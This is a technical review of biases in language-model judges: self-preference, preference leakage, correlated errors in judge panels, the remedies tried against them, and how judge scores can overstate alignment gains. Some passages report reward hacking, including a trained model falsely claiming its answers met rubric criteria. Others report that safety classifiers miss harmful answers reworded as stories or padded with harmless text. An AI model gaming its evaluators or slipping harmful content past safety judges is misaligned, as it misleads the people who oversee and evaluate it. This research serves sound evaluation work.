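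The makeup of the panel also affected individual results. When one judge on a panel came from the same family as one of the two competitors, 18.5% of outcomes differed from those of a balanced panel of all four families. That figure includes changes from any cause, and close pairs can change for many reasons. A panel with only the Gemma judge differed on 58.3% of outcomes, mostly because of that judge's position bias.

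Like the leakage score, this method misses any bias that all the judges share. Suppose Qwen writes the longest answers and every judge gives it 5 extra points for length. Those points are counted in q_c along with real quality, so Qwen's lift is still 7.6. The method also misses the preference for formatting that judges from several vendors have shown. Detecting these biases requires human labels or pairs of answers that differ only in the feature in question.

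### Other models from the same vendor

Replacing a judge with another model from the same vendor may do little to reduce the bias. On the programming tests in the study by Pombal and colleagues, GPT-5 wrongly passed failed tests 11.9 times as often when the code came from GPT-oss-120B as when it came from unrelated models. GPT-oss-120B was 9.0 times as likely to wrongly pass GPT-5's failures as those of unrelated models, and 6.0 times as likely to wrongly pass its own. GPT-5's mistakes are hard to spot, which may explain part of the 9.0 figure. That can't easily explain the 11.9 figure, because GPT-oss-120B is weaker at programming than GPT-5.

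Some model families don't behave this way. On the same tests, Gemma 3 27B had a ratio of 1.04 when judging its siblings. On the medical benchmark, the two Llama 4 judges were less lenient toward each other than toward unrelated models.

### What a panel dilutes

Suppose five judges score every model on a leaderboard. One of them adds 10 points to its own model's score, and all five add 10 points to any model that writes long answers. Averaging the five scores cuts the first bonus to 2 points and leaves the second at 10.

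The early argument for panels was based on the first kind of bias. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) combined three small models from different vendors: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. Together they cost a seventh to an eighth as much as GPT-4 Turbo. On questions with reference answers from Natural Questions, the panel's chance-corrected agreement with people was 0.763 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.627 for GPT-4. The panel's estimates of other models' accuracy also differed less from the human figures than any single judge's.

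GPT-4 was at a disadvantage in this comparison, since a prompt telling it not to overthink raised its agreement to 0.725. The task was mostly to check whether an answer matched the reference. The panel also had little advantage over its best member, Claude 3 Haiku, which alone reached 0.749 on the same questions and slightly beat the panel on another set.

Pombal and colleagues tested a panel of five newer judges, each from a different family, that decided by majority vote. The table shows the rate at which a judge or the panel wrongly passed a model's failed programming tests, divided by the rate for models from other families.

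| Model that wrote the code | Judging its own code | Panel's vote |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.2 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The panel removed most of GPT-5's advantage, but it was still four times as likely to excuse GPT-5's failures as those of unrelated models. GPT-5 has only one of the five votes, so at least two judges from other families must have made the same mistake each time. Much of the remaining advantage therefore probably comes from judges missing the same difficult bugs. On the instruction-following tests, GPT-5's ratio fell from 1.5 to 1.1, a change that could be due to chance.

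Pombal and colleagues attribute the panel's benefit mainly to accurate judges and, to a lesser extent, to judges from varied model families. The regression they cite doesn't support this. It predicts the average self-preference of a panel's members when each judges alone, not that of their combined vote. It also associates greater accuracy with more self-preference.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

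A judge can also favor a model from another vendor because the two get the same questions wrong. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this with a similarity score:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two models would give the same answer if they had nothing in common except their accuracy. For example, two models that each get 80% of five-option questions right would both be right 64% of the time. They would both be wrong 4% of the time, and a quarter of those wrong answers would match by chance, so expected agreement is 65%. If they actually agree on 79% of the questions, their similarity is (0.79 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65) = 0.4. The published version also uses the probabilities the models give to each option.

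Nine judges then marked free-text answers by 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. Models more similar to the judge tended to score higher (average correlation 0.84). More accurate models also tend to be more similar to a good judge, but after controlling for accuracy, the correlations were still 0.35 to 0.65, and all were statistically significant. For example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama was more accurate (51% against 41% on the multiple-choice version).

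Leaving the judge's own model off the leaderboard isn't enough to make the scores fair, because the judge may still overrate similar models. This can happen even if it has no preference for them, since it may share their mistakes and mark wrong answers as correct. An answer key would help catch those mistakes, but it wouldn't correct for the judge's preferences between two correct answers.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how common these shared mistakes are. On one leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so people would also agree more than 33% of the time.

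Being from the same company raised this agreement by only 2 points. Accuracy mattered more. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than an average pair. On a second leaderboard, with 349 open models, company and architecture mattered more than accuracy. Models from different vendors can also be very similar. When a model from Google and one from the vendor Writer were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

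When Kim and colleagues graded other models against one model's answers, that model overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own vendor. It underrated more accurate models because it gave no credit for correct answers to questions it had got wrong.

### How many votes does a panel really have?

Shared mistakes reduce what a panel adds. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of r, statisticians estimate the number of independent judges that would carry the same information as

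effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to nine judges from seven families. The judges classified whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the gold label was the majority view of 100 people. The correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent ones. With the same correlation, adding more judges would bring that number closer to 2.6 but never above it.

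The nine-judge panel was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. A panel of independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. On three other tests the best single judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points, although identifying the best judge requires gold labels. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

Varying the vendor helped little. Pairs of judges from the same family had a correlation only 0.05 higher than other pairs, and the highest correlation (0.60) was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different vendors. Using only the best judge from each family reduced the effective number of independent judges to 1.9. Part of that drop comes from having seven judges instead of nine, since seven with the original correlation would be equivalent to 2.1 independent ones. The reliable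 methods for weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

The panel was worth only 2.7 independent judges even on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, and only 2.0 on a separate test with clearer answers. Some of the "errors" in this study may still be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

More capable judges may be even less independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared several panels on the same 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench 2, a test for judges.

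| Panel | Average accuracy of its judges | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three judges from different vendors made more similar errors than the three Gemini models did. Combining strong and weak judges gave the most independent panel, but the weak judges were often wrong, and the panel's vote was less accurate than that of the three strong judges.

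Mistakes in the gold labels may explain part of the high correlation. Suppose two judges each err on 5% of pairs, independently of each other, and 4% of the labels are wrong. Both judges will usually disagree with a wrong label, so their measured errors will have a correlation of about 0.4 even though their real errors are uncorrelated. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping labels at random hardly changed the correlation for their small open models. But those models make so many errors of their own that a few bad labels have little effect, so the check is weak evidence about strong judges. Kohli avoided RewardBench 2 because language models supplied some of its labels.

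Wrongly assuming that votes are independent can also make a result look more certain than it is. Ten judges comparing two systems on 100 prompts cast 1,000 votes, but there are still only 100 prompts. Hossain and colleagues drew many such samples from one category of RewardBench 2. They found a statistically significant difference in 79% of samples when they treated every vote as independent, and in 52% when they treated each prompt as one observation. On math, the two methods almost always agreed. One side's answers were better in this test, so the extra significant results overstated the certainty but were not false. If the two systems were equally good, treating every vote as independent would find a winner too often.

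Even a different type of judge may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and decision models, another kind of judge, made correlated errors, and that using more expensive versions from each vendor didn't change this. The cause may be shared training, or it may be that the human raters followed conventions missing from the instructions, which led every judge to differ from the raters in the same way.

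### Pulling judges toward a consensus

Some researchers use a panel to correct its members. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, had ten models answer 500 Arena-Hard prompts and judge one another in pairs. Each judge's verdicts produced a separate set of ratings by the Elo method from chess:

change in rating = K × (result − expected result)

With the usual K of 32, a win between equally rated models adds 32 × (1 − 0.5) = 16 points. The researchers trained a small neural network to choose K for each comparison and to count the win as less than 1, based partly on how closely each answer resembled the judge's own. If it chose 20 and 0.7, the win would add 20 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 4 points. They needed no human labels because they trained the network to bring every judge's ratings closer to the average of all ten.

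Before the correction, judges' ratings of their own models differed from the other judges' average by −21% to +56%. Afterwards the range was −15% to +4%. On 100 new prompts, the judges' average correlation with human ratings rose from 0.65 to 0.81. But the plain average of the ten judges' uncorrected ratings had a correlation of 0.89, so anyone who already has all ten ratings would do better to average them.

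Agreement among judges is also a poor measure of success. When Zhang and colleagues removed the comparison with the judge's own answer, the corrected judges agreed with one another slightly more, but their correlation with people fell to 0.51, lower than with no correction. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that if most judges favor wordy answers, pulling the others toward the average could strengthen that bias.

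### What a new vendor removes

The table assumes that one judge replaces another from a different vendor.

| Bias | What the change removes | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preference | The old judge's bonus for its own answers | A bonus for the new judge's answers, if its model is also on the leaderboard |
| Family preference | The old judge's bonus for its relatives | A bonus for the new judge's relatives |
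| Preference leakage | The bonus for models trained on the old judge's data | Undisclosed links between the new judge and the training data |
| Length bias | Only what the new judge doesn't share, which varies by model and prompt | Any preference for length that both judges have |
| Formatting bias | Often little, judging by models from 2024 and 2025 | A common preference for headings, lists and bold type |
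| Position bias | Nothing predictable, since rates differ widely between judges | The new judge's own position bias, which requires judging in both orders |
| Shared error | Mistakes that only the old judge made | Mistakes that capable models from many vendors make |

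## Can prompts, rubrics or calibration correct a judge?

A better prompt can bring a judge's verdicts closer to people's, but it does not reliably remove the judge's biases. In a test that compared several remedies with human votes as the reference, calibration on separate comparisons more than halved the bias, while warning the judge to be fair had no visible effect.

The table lists the main remedies that keep the same judge. The last column matters because a remedy tested only against other models' scores may just make the judge agree with those models.

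| Remedy | What it targets | Cost | Tested against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning the judge to be impartial | Self-preference and preference leakage | A sentence in the prompt | Human votes |
| Rewriting the answers first | Self-preference and preference leakage | Extra work or a model call per answer | Human votes, answer keys |
| Calibration | A steady bias toward known models | Separate comparisons in advance | Human votes |
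| Reasoning before the verdict | Errors in general | Longer output | Human votes, programs, other models |
| Reasoning and scores, in both orders | Position bias and errors in general | Two calls with longer output | Human votes |
| Yes-or-no criteria | Verdicts based on an overall impression | Writing and checking each criterion | Programs |
| Choosing dimension by dimension | Self-preference | A longer prompt | Other models only |

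### Asking the judge to be fair

Li and colleagues tried five remedies for preference leakage with GPT-4 as the judge. The error gap is how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favored the answer linked to it than it wrongly favored the other answer.

| Remedy | Error gap |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 points |
| Warning against self-preference | 18.3 points |
| Reasoning step by step | 15.6 points |
| Paraphrasing before judging | 18.7 points |
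| Calibration, one correction for all comparisons | 20.7 points |
| Calibration, separate corrections for similar comparisons | 7.3 points |

The paper doesn't report the number of comparisons or margins of error, so changes of one to three points may be noise. The warning may have failed because a judge can't set aside a preference it can't detect. In the same study, judges mostly failed to recognize answers from models trained on their data.

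Judges' prompts often include an instruction to ignore length, but its effect is hard to isolate. Lukassen and colleagues, for example, gave the instruction to every judge, so their results can't show what it changed.

The evidence is firmer for removing statements of who wrote the text. Chae and colleagues found that the label "your own selection" raised scores. But removing such statements mainly helps when a model reviews its own draft.

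### Rewriting the answers

Paraphrasing did not narrow the error gap, although removing distinctive style had nearly halved the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini. These results are compatible because a lower leakage score means only that two judges agree more, and their verdicts may be no closer to people's.

Replacing two words with synonyms, as Mahbub and Feng did, helped in a test with an answer key, but Mistral-Small still chose wrongly in about two-thirds of the cases where its own answer was incorrect. A heavier rewrite might better hide who wrote the answer, but it could also repair a weak argument or damage a good one, in which case the judge would be grading the rewriter's work.

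### How calibration works

Calibration adjusts the judge's probabilities afterwards, without changing its prompt. If the judge prefers one answer to another with probability σ(δ + b), where δ is the real difference in quality and b is the bias, calibration estimates b from separate comparisons and subtracts it from δ + b in later ones.

In an invented example, people compare answers by two models and split evenly, but the judge chooses the answer by the model trained on its data 60% of the time. That corresponds to a bias of about 0.4, because σ(0.4) is 60%. The correction then works in three steps:

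1. The judge gives the related model's answer a 55% chance of being better. On the scale used inside σ, this is 0.2.
2. Subtracting the bias gives 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2.
3. Converting back gives σ(−0.2), or 45%, so the other answer now wins.

A confident verdict changes less. A probability of 90% becomes 86%, and the related model still wins.

The human votes are essential in this example. If people had also chosen the related model 60% of the time, the bias would be zero, and subtracting 0.4 would take away credit the model deserved. Li and colleagues describe their method only briefly and don't explain how they use human votes in the estimate.

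A single correction can also be wrong for most comparisons. Suppose the bias is 0.8 for writing questions and zero for math. Subtracting 0.4 everywhere leaves half the bias in writing and creates an opposite bias in math. The successful version avoids this by estimating the bias from comparisons similar to the one being corrected. The single correction widened the gap to 20.7 points, for reasons that are less clear. Any shift against the answers linked to GPT-4 should narrow the gap, so either the estimated shift went the wrong way or the change is noise.

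A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean fewer mistakes. Suppose GPT-4 wrongly favors the linked answer in 30% of cases and the other in 12%. If calibration changes these rates to 24% and 17%, the gap falls from 18 points to 7, but the judge may be wrong about as often overall. The paper doesn't report overall accuracy. A gap of zero may not be the right target either, because mistakes in the human votes can give even a perfect judge a nonzero gap. The same problem can affect Saito and colleagues' measure of length bias.

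The result is still the best evidence for any of the five remedies, because the gold labels came from people and the reduction was large. Applying the remedy requires knowing which models are related to the judge, which developers often don't disclose. It also requires new comparisons whenever the judge changes.

### Reasoning before the verdict

Asking a judge to reason before it answers gives it a chance to find an error. Chen, Wei and colleagues reported that this reduces harmful self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues tested the claim with their control, which replaces the judge's own wrong answer with another model's. A program supplied the gold labels. The table averages the results for the five judges they tested both ways, two Llama and three Qwen2.5 models.

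| Task | Harmful rate, no reasoning | Harmful rate, reasoning | Surplus over control, no reasoning | Surplus over control, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 38% | 37% | 2 points | 9 points |
| Multiple choice | 56% | 60% | 13 points | 3 points |
| Code | 31% | 29% | 5 points | 2 points |

Reasoning hardly changed the harmful rate, which is how often the judges voted for their own wrong answers. The surplus, the part of that rate specific to the judge's own text, fell on two tasks and rose on the third. Roytburg and colleagues describe self-preference as rising on the multiple-choice test, where the harmful rate rose for four of the five judges but the surplus fell for all five.

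Individual judges varied even more. Reasoning raised Qwen2.5-14B's surplus on math from −2.8 to 18.4 points and lowered Llama 3.3 70B's surplus on multiple choice from 23.3 to 9.7 points. Some of this variation may come from differences between the samples. The multiple-choice results for Llama include 591 wrong answers with reasoning and 58 without it, so the two sets of figures probably don't cover the same cases.

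Yang and colleagues also found that reasoning before judging sometimes slightly raised self-preference, but they measured self-preference only against quality scores from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Reasoning is unlikely to help much when a judge repeats the error it made while answering. Giving the judge a correct solution addresses that problem more directly, as it did for GPT-4 on the math questions in the MT-Bench study.

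### Closer to people, but not less biased

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik compared a minimal prompt with a combined strategy on 400 human verdicts from MT-Bench and 200 LLMBar pairs in which one answer is clearly better. In the combined strategy, the judge reasons step by step, scores each answer from 1 to 5 on accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning, and then gives a verdict. It does this with the answers in each order, and if the two verdicts differ, the result is a tie. A positive formatting score means the judge prefers markdown, and a positive length score means it prefers longer text. Each cell shows the figure for the minimal prompt, followed by the figure for the combined strategy.

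| Judge | Agreement on MT-Bench | Agreement on LLMBar | Formatting score | Length score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% → 69.5% | 74.0% → 78.0% | +0.68 → +0.73 | −0.12 → +0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% → 71.0% | 80.0% → 81.0% | – | +0.24 → +0.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% → 69.5% | 66.5% → 53.5% | +0.40 → +0.35 | +0.44 → +0.56 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% → 65.7% | 73.4% → 65.3% | – | −0.04 → +0.28 |
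| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% → 65.5% | 83.5% → 76.5% | +0.76 → +0.74 | +0.40 → +0.32 |

On MT-Bench, agreement with people rose by 11.5 points for Claude and 7.5 for Gemini Flash, gains too large to be chance. But the formatting bias scores barely moved, and four of the five length bias scores rose.

A judge's agreement with people can improve without its bias falling, partly because the strategy changes how often it declares a tie. People called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs ties. Gemini Flash did so for 4% with the minimal prompt and 16% with the combined strategy. Judging in both orders, without the longer prompt, had already raised its agreement by 4.7 points, so much of its gain probably came from no longer picking a winner in close cases.

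Claude's gain had a different source. With the minimal prompt, it declared ties as often as people did, but probably on the wrong pairs, since its agreement was the lowest of the five. Reasoning alone cut its ties from 24% to 4% and raised its agreement by 7.3 points.

In LLMBar, one answer is always better, so every tie is an error. The combined strategy lowered agreement on this benchmark by 7 to 13 points for three judges. Reasoning in a single order worked better, raising Claude's agreement from 74% to 87%, GPT-4o's from 73.4% to 76.4% and Llama's from 66.5% to 70.5%. The two Gemini models gained little or nothing.

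Reasoning alone also did more to reduce the preference for formatting. Claude's score fell from +0.68 to +0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from +0.76 to +0.60, which is still a strong preference. But reasoning raised the length score of every judge except Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose score stayed the same. Some of these changes are small for a set of 50 questions, but none suggests that reasoning corrects length bias. Soumik found no strategy that reduced it in every judge.

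The combined strategy needs two calls per comparison, which together cost about $0.001 with Gemini Flash and $0.015 with Claude. Gemini Flash, the cheaper judge, also had the highest agreement on MT-Bench.

### Criteria and dimensions

A rubric replaces one broad question with several narrow ones. Pombal and colleagues found less self-preference when open-weight judges checked instructions one by one than when they compared whole answers. But GPT-5 was still far more likely to wrongly mark a failed programming test as passed when it had written the code itself. Narrow questions reduce the influence of a judge's preferences, but they don't help it detect a bug that it missed when writing the code.

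Good criteria also take a lot of work to write. HealthBench, for example, has almost ten for each conversation, all written by people. A simpler method is to have the judge score a few general qualities before picking a winner. When Soumik tested this without the reasoning step, agreement on MT-Bench changed by between −1.0 and +2.2 points, and none of the changes was clearly more than chance. The judge's verdict was separate from its scores and didn't have to match them, so an overall impression could still decide the result.

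Yang and colleagues tried a similar method on four judges that strongly favored their own answers. They told each judge to pick the better answer on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and then make a final choice. Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average. Most of that drop came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose self-preference score fell by 69.9%, from 0.307 to about 0.09. The average reduction for the other three was about 10% or 19%, depending on how the researchers calculated the 31.5% average.

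It is also unclear what the judges did differently. The paper describes the final verdict as a majority vote over the five choices, but under the published prompt, the judge must decide on overall quality and output only a single letter. A judge that can't reason before replying would never write down the five choices. Simply naming the five qualities in the prompt may have changed its verdict.

No human or programmatic labels support the 31.5% figure. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored the answers on the same five qualities to decide which were equally good, so the new prompt may have led the judges to apply those models' criteria.

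The score counts only answers that the judge picks in both orders, so it can also fall if the judge becomes less consistent. If half of LongCat's consistent verdicts had started to change with the order, its score would have halved without any change in whom it favored. Yang and colleagues report that the judges could still identify clearly better answers, but pairs with a clearly better answer were much easier to judge than pairs of equally good ones.

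### Changing the judge's activations

*Breaking the Mirror* (Roytburg, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses steering vectors, which change the judge's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) instead of its prompt. A common way to build such a vector is to take the average difference in activations between two sets of cases, such as biased and unbiased verdicts. Adding or subtracting the vector during judging can then push the model toward one kind of verdict.

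The method depends on having the right examples. Roytburg and colleagues later warned that interventions may target the wrong cause if researchers don't first separate self-preference from ordinary judging errors. On the code tasks, for instance, Qwen2.5-3B voted for other models' wrong answers about as often as for its own, so a vector built from its votes would mostly capture its uncertainty about code.

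A vector could also overcorrect. A judge that always voted against its own answers would have no harmful self-preference, but it would also reject its correct answers. Tests therefore need to include cases where the judge's answer is better. The method also requires access to the model's internals, so outside users of commercial judges such as GPT-5 or Claude can't use it.

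## What does a higher judge score show about an alignment method?

An alignment method is a way of training a model to behave as people want, and many papers test one by showing that a judge prefers the trained model's answers. The answers may have become better, or the model may have learned what the judge rewards. Once the noise in a judge's score averages out, the formula from *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* gives

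gain in score = gain in quality + change in the bonus from bias

If a judge's bias adds 5 points to a model's score both before and after training, it cancels out when the two scores are subtracted. The bias distorts the measured gain only if training changes how many points it adds.

### Taking a 10-point gain apart

In an invented study, a team trains a small chat model and uses one model family, Alder, for three jobs:

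1. An Alder model writes answers to the training prompts, and the team fine-tunes the small model on them.
2. Alder and the small model both answer new prompts. Alder picks the better answer to each, and the team trains the small model on these pairs.
3. Alder compares the small model's answers with those of an unrelated baseline model.

The small model's win rate rises from 40% before step 1 to 50% after step 2. Preference leakage starts in step 1, where the small model learns Alder's style. In step 2, self-preference makes Alder pick its own answers too often, which pushes the small model further toward that style. Length and formatting bias shape the training data in step 2 and raise the score in step 3.

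Suppose length accounts for 3 of the 10 points, formatting for 1, leakage for 2, self-preference for 1 and better answers for 3. The team could find out most of this by repeating the comparison before and after training under different conditions.

| Comparison | Gain | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Alder judges the ordinary answers | 10 points | – |
| Alder judges answers of matched length | 7 points | Length (3) |
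| An unrelated judge, matched length | 4 points | Leakage (2) and self-preference (1) |
| People, matched length, formatting removed | 3 points | Formatting (1) |

The unrelated judge can't separate leakage from self-preference, because both raise the score by making the small model write like Alder. To separate them, the team would have to repeat step 2 with people choosing the answers. The formatting point remains when the judge changes because judges from different vendors often share a preference for the same formatting. On prompts with checkable answers, a program could show whether the last 3 points come partly from more correct answers or only from better writing.

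The effects of length, formatting and useful detail on a judge score are hard to separate cleanly. Lists make answers longer, so matching answers for length also removes some of the effect of formatting, and it can remove credit for useful detail. A second judge used to check the gain also has to be good at the task. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested on MT-Bench, but 19th on JudgeBench, which tests whether judges can recognize correct answers.

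### A published example

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, proposed a variant of DPO that doesn't need a frozen copy of the original model. Its internal reward for an answer is

reward = β × average log probability per token

where β is a constant. Training pushes the preferred answer's reward above the rejected one's by a set margin. The researchers relied mainly on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench to compare it with other methods.

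Their best model started from Google's Gemma 2 9B. Training raised its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 51.1% to 72.4%, compared with 55.0% for the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo. A separate reward model, ArmoRM, had chosen the training answers, so the AlpacaEval judge did not label the data. But the researchers used only automated scores during development. When they submitted the model to Chatbot Arena, it ranked 25th, up from 36th for the original Gemma. People therefore preferred the trained model to the original, but 25th place is more modest than a 17-point lead over GPT-4 Turbo suggests.

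A judge's win rate also doesn't predict the share of people who would prefer a model. *Gemma 2* (2024) reports that human voters rated the original Gemma 2 9B almost the same as the March 2023 GPT-4 (1187 and 1186), which implies a win rate of about 50%. On Arena-Hard's harder prompts, the judge gave the original Gemma a win rate of 40.8% against the same GPT-4, and 59.1% after the new training.

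Results for Llama 3 8B Instruct show what a judge score can miss. The researchers trained the model with three learning rates, which set how much each training step changes it.

| Version | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Math (GSM8K) | Knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before SimPO | 26.0% | 78.5% | 61.7% |
| Low learning rate | 38.8% | 77.9% | 62.6% |
| Middle learning rate | 44.6% | 77.0% | 62.3% |
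| High learning rate | 53.7% | 57.4% | 54.9% |

The researchers released the last version, and users then reported that it had become worse at such tests. The middle version kept two-thirds of the AlpacaEval gain and lost only 1.5 points in math. Gemma's math score barely changed, so such losses aren't inevitable.

The choice of training labels affected the score more than the choice of method. When PairRM chose the training answers for Llama, DPO reached 40.3% and SimPO 44.7%. When ArmoRM chose them, DPO reached 48.2% and SimPO 53.7%. Switching to ArmoRM's better labels added 8 to 9 points, while switching from DPO to SimPO added 4 to 6. With ArmoRM's labels, the two methods had the same raw win rate (47.5%). If a paper changed both the labels and the method, the whole gain could easily be attributed to the method.

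### Why a high correlation with human votes is not enough

Researchers often justify using AlpacaEval by its agreement with people. *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024), for example, cites the 0.98 correlation with Chatbot Arena that Dubois and colleagues found across 38 models. But that correlation doesn't validate the judge's score for a model trained to raise that score. Among ordinary models, general ability raises both judge scores and human votes, whereas training toward a judge can raise judge scores without increasing human votes.

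The correlation was also lower in a later test of 23 models. In *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025) found a correlation of 0.75 for AlpacaEval with length control and 0.76 without it. They suggest that their stronger models were harder to rank. IFEval, which doesn't use a judge, had a correlation of 0.92.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *Rubric Dropout* that a judge's score stopped tracking quality during training. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored the model's answers to the hard questions in HealthBench. The two scores rose together until about step 240, when Claude's peaked at 31.2%. Claude's score then fell, while GPT-4o mini's kept rising to 72%. On science questions, Claude's score fell 21.5 points from its peak.

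The researchers point out that a fixed bias in either judge would shift that judge's whole curve up or down, so it could not make one curve fall while the other rises. But Claude's errors might have changed as the answers changed, and no people graded these answers. The proposed remedy, randomly ignoring 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, made the late decline smaller but barely changed the peak on the medical questions. Stopping at the peak would have avoided much of the damage, but a judge used to decide when to stop is no longer an independent check on the result.

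*OPD Before RL* (2026) reports another kind of gaming. During training, a model increasingly claimed that its answers met the criteria, even when they lacked the required derivation or explanation. One set of answers averaged 0.83 under the original scoring and 0.42 when a model regraded them with instructions to look for such shortcuts.

Choosing training answers also requires a different skill from ranking models. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated with reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the overall correlation came from GPT-5 recognizing which prompts tended to get good answers. When GPT-5 picked the best of the four, its choices improved on random choice by only 21% as much as a perfect judge's would have.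 Landesberg accepts that overall agreement can still be suitable for comparing models across many prompts.

Agreement with labels can be misleading for other reasons. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge agreed with people on 80% of the 15 cases used to tune its prompt, but on 51.9% of the full set of 54. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) found that rules ignoring the quality being tested could reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets.

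### Judge scores and separate tests

In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues tested whether gains in judge scores carry over to knowledge, instruction following and safety. They combined 19 existing tests that have known answers into one benchmark, then used it to measure versions of Llama 3 8B before and after DPO. The table shows the change in points for models first trained with supervised fine-tuning on three different datasets.

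| Fine-tuning data | Arena-Hard | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | +8.1 | −1.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 |
| Magpie | +22.8 | −1.8 | +1.9 | +5.0 |
| UltraChat | +4.6 | −1.8 | −2.0 | +0.6 |

The judge's score rose much more than any of the others, and the knowledge score fell slightly each time. The changes in instruction following are within the margin of error. The claim in the paper's abstract that judge preferences don't correlate with these measures is too strong. Safety improved most where the judge's score rose most, and among eight leading models, Arena-Hard had correlations of 0.40 and 0.51 with two collections of standard tests. A small loss of knowledge also doesn't rule out better chat answers. But the results do show that a judge score can't replace separate tests of these abilities.

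Feuer and colleagues also altered a model's answers and measured how much its Arena-Hard score fell, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the score by 13%, shortening the answers as much as possible lowered it by 63%, and using an obnoxious, sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. They conclude that style affects judges' scores more than factual accuracy does. But GPT-4o mini may have missed many of the errors, and the shortened answers may have lost useful content. Either way, a developer can raise this score more by fixing the tone of answers than by correcting their facts.

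### Style can change a safety score

For safety claims, the judge usually decides whether an answer is harmful. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four models built for this task on 100 answers, half of which people had labeled harmful. Another model then rewrote the answers as stories. A person who labeled the stories without seeing the old labels gave each one the same label as before, so the rewriting had not made the answers safer.

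| Judge | Harmful answers missed, original | Harmful answers missed, as stories |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's judge | 12% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% |
| LLaMA Guard | 4% | 2% |

Including false alarms, HarmBench's judge would have counted 55 of the 100 original answers as harmful but only 39 of the stories. If an alignment method merely made a model answer in a more literary style, this judge's scores could show a large safety improvement where there was none. Each percentage is based on only 50 harmful answers, and LLaMA Guard's results show that not every judge has this weakness. Deliberate attacks had larger effects. Adding harmless text before and after each answer made WildGuard miss every harmful one.

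Giving a judge a better definition of safety may not be enough to change its verdicts. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges and found that they could learn from new information, but seldom changed their verdicts when the context or definition conflicted with how they already assessed safety.

### The case for judged benchmarks

Judges make many experiments affordable. Liu and colleagues put the cost of evaluating one model on AlpacaEval at about $10. Meng and colleagues compared nine training methods in four setups, so scoring the 36 final models on AlpacaEval would cost about $360. Few research groups could pay people to grade that many models, let alone the versions they discard.

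Comparing two methods with the same starting model, data and judge is also safer than relying on one method's total gain, because any bias that affects both equally cancels out. But one method may benefit more from a bias than the other. In one of the SimPO setups, another method, CPO, scored 1.6 points higher than SimPO on Arena-Hard, with answers about 50% longer, but 8.3 points lower on length-controlled AlpacaEval.

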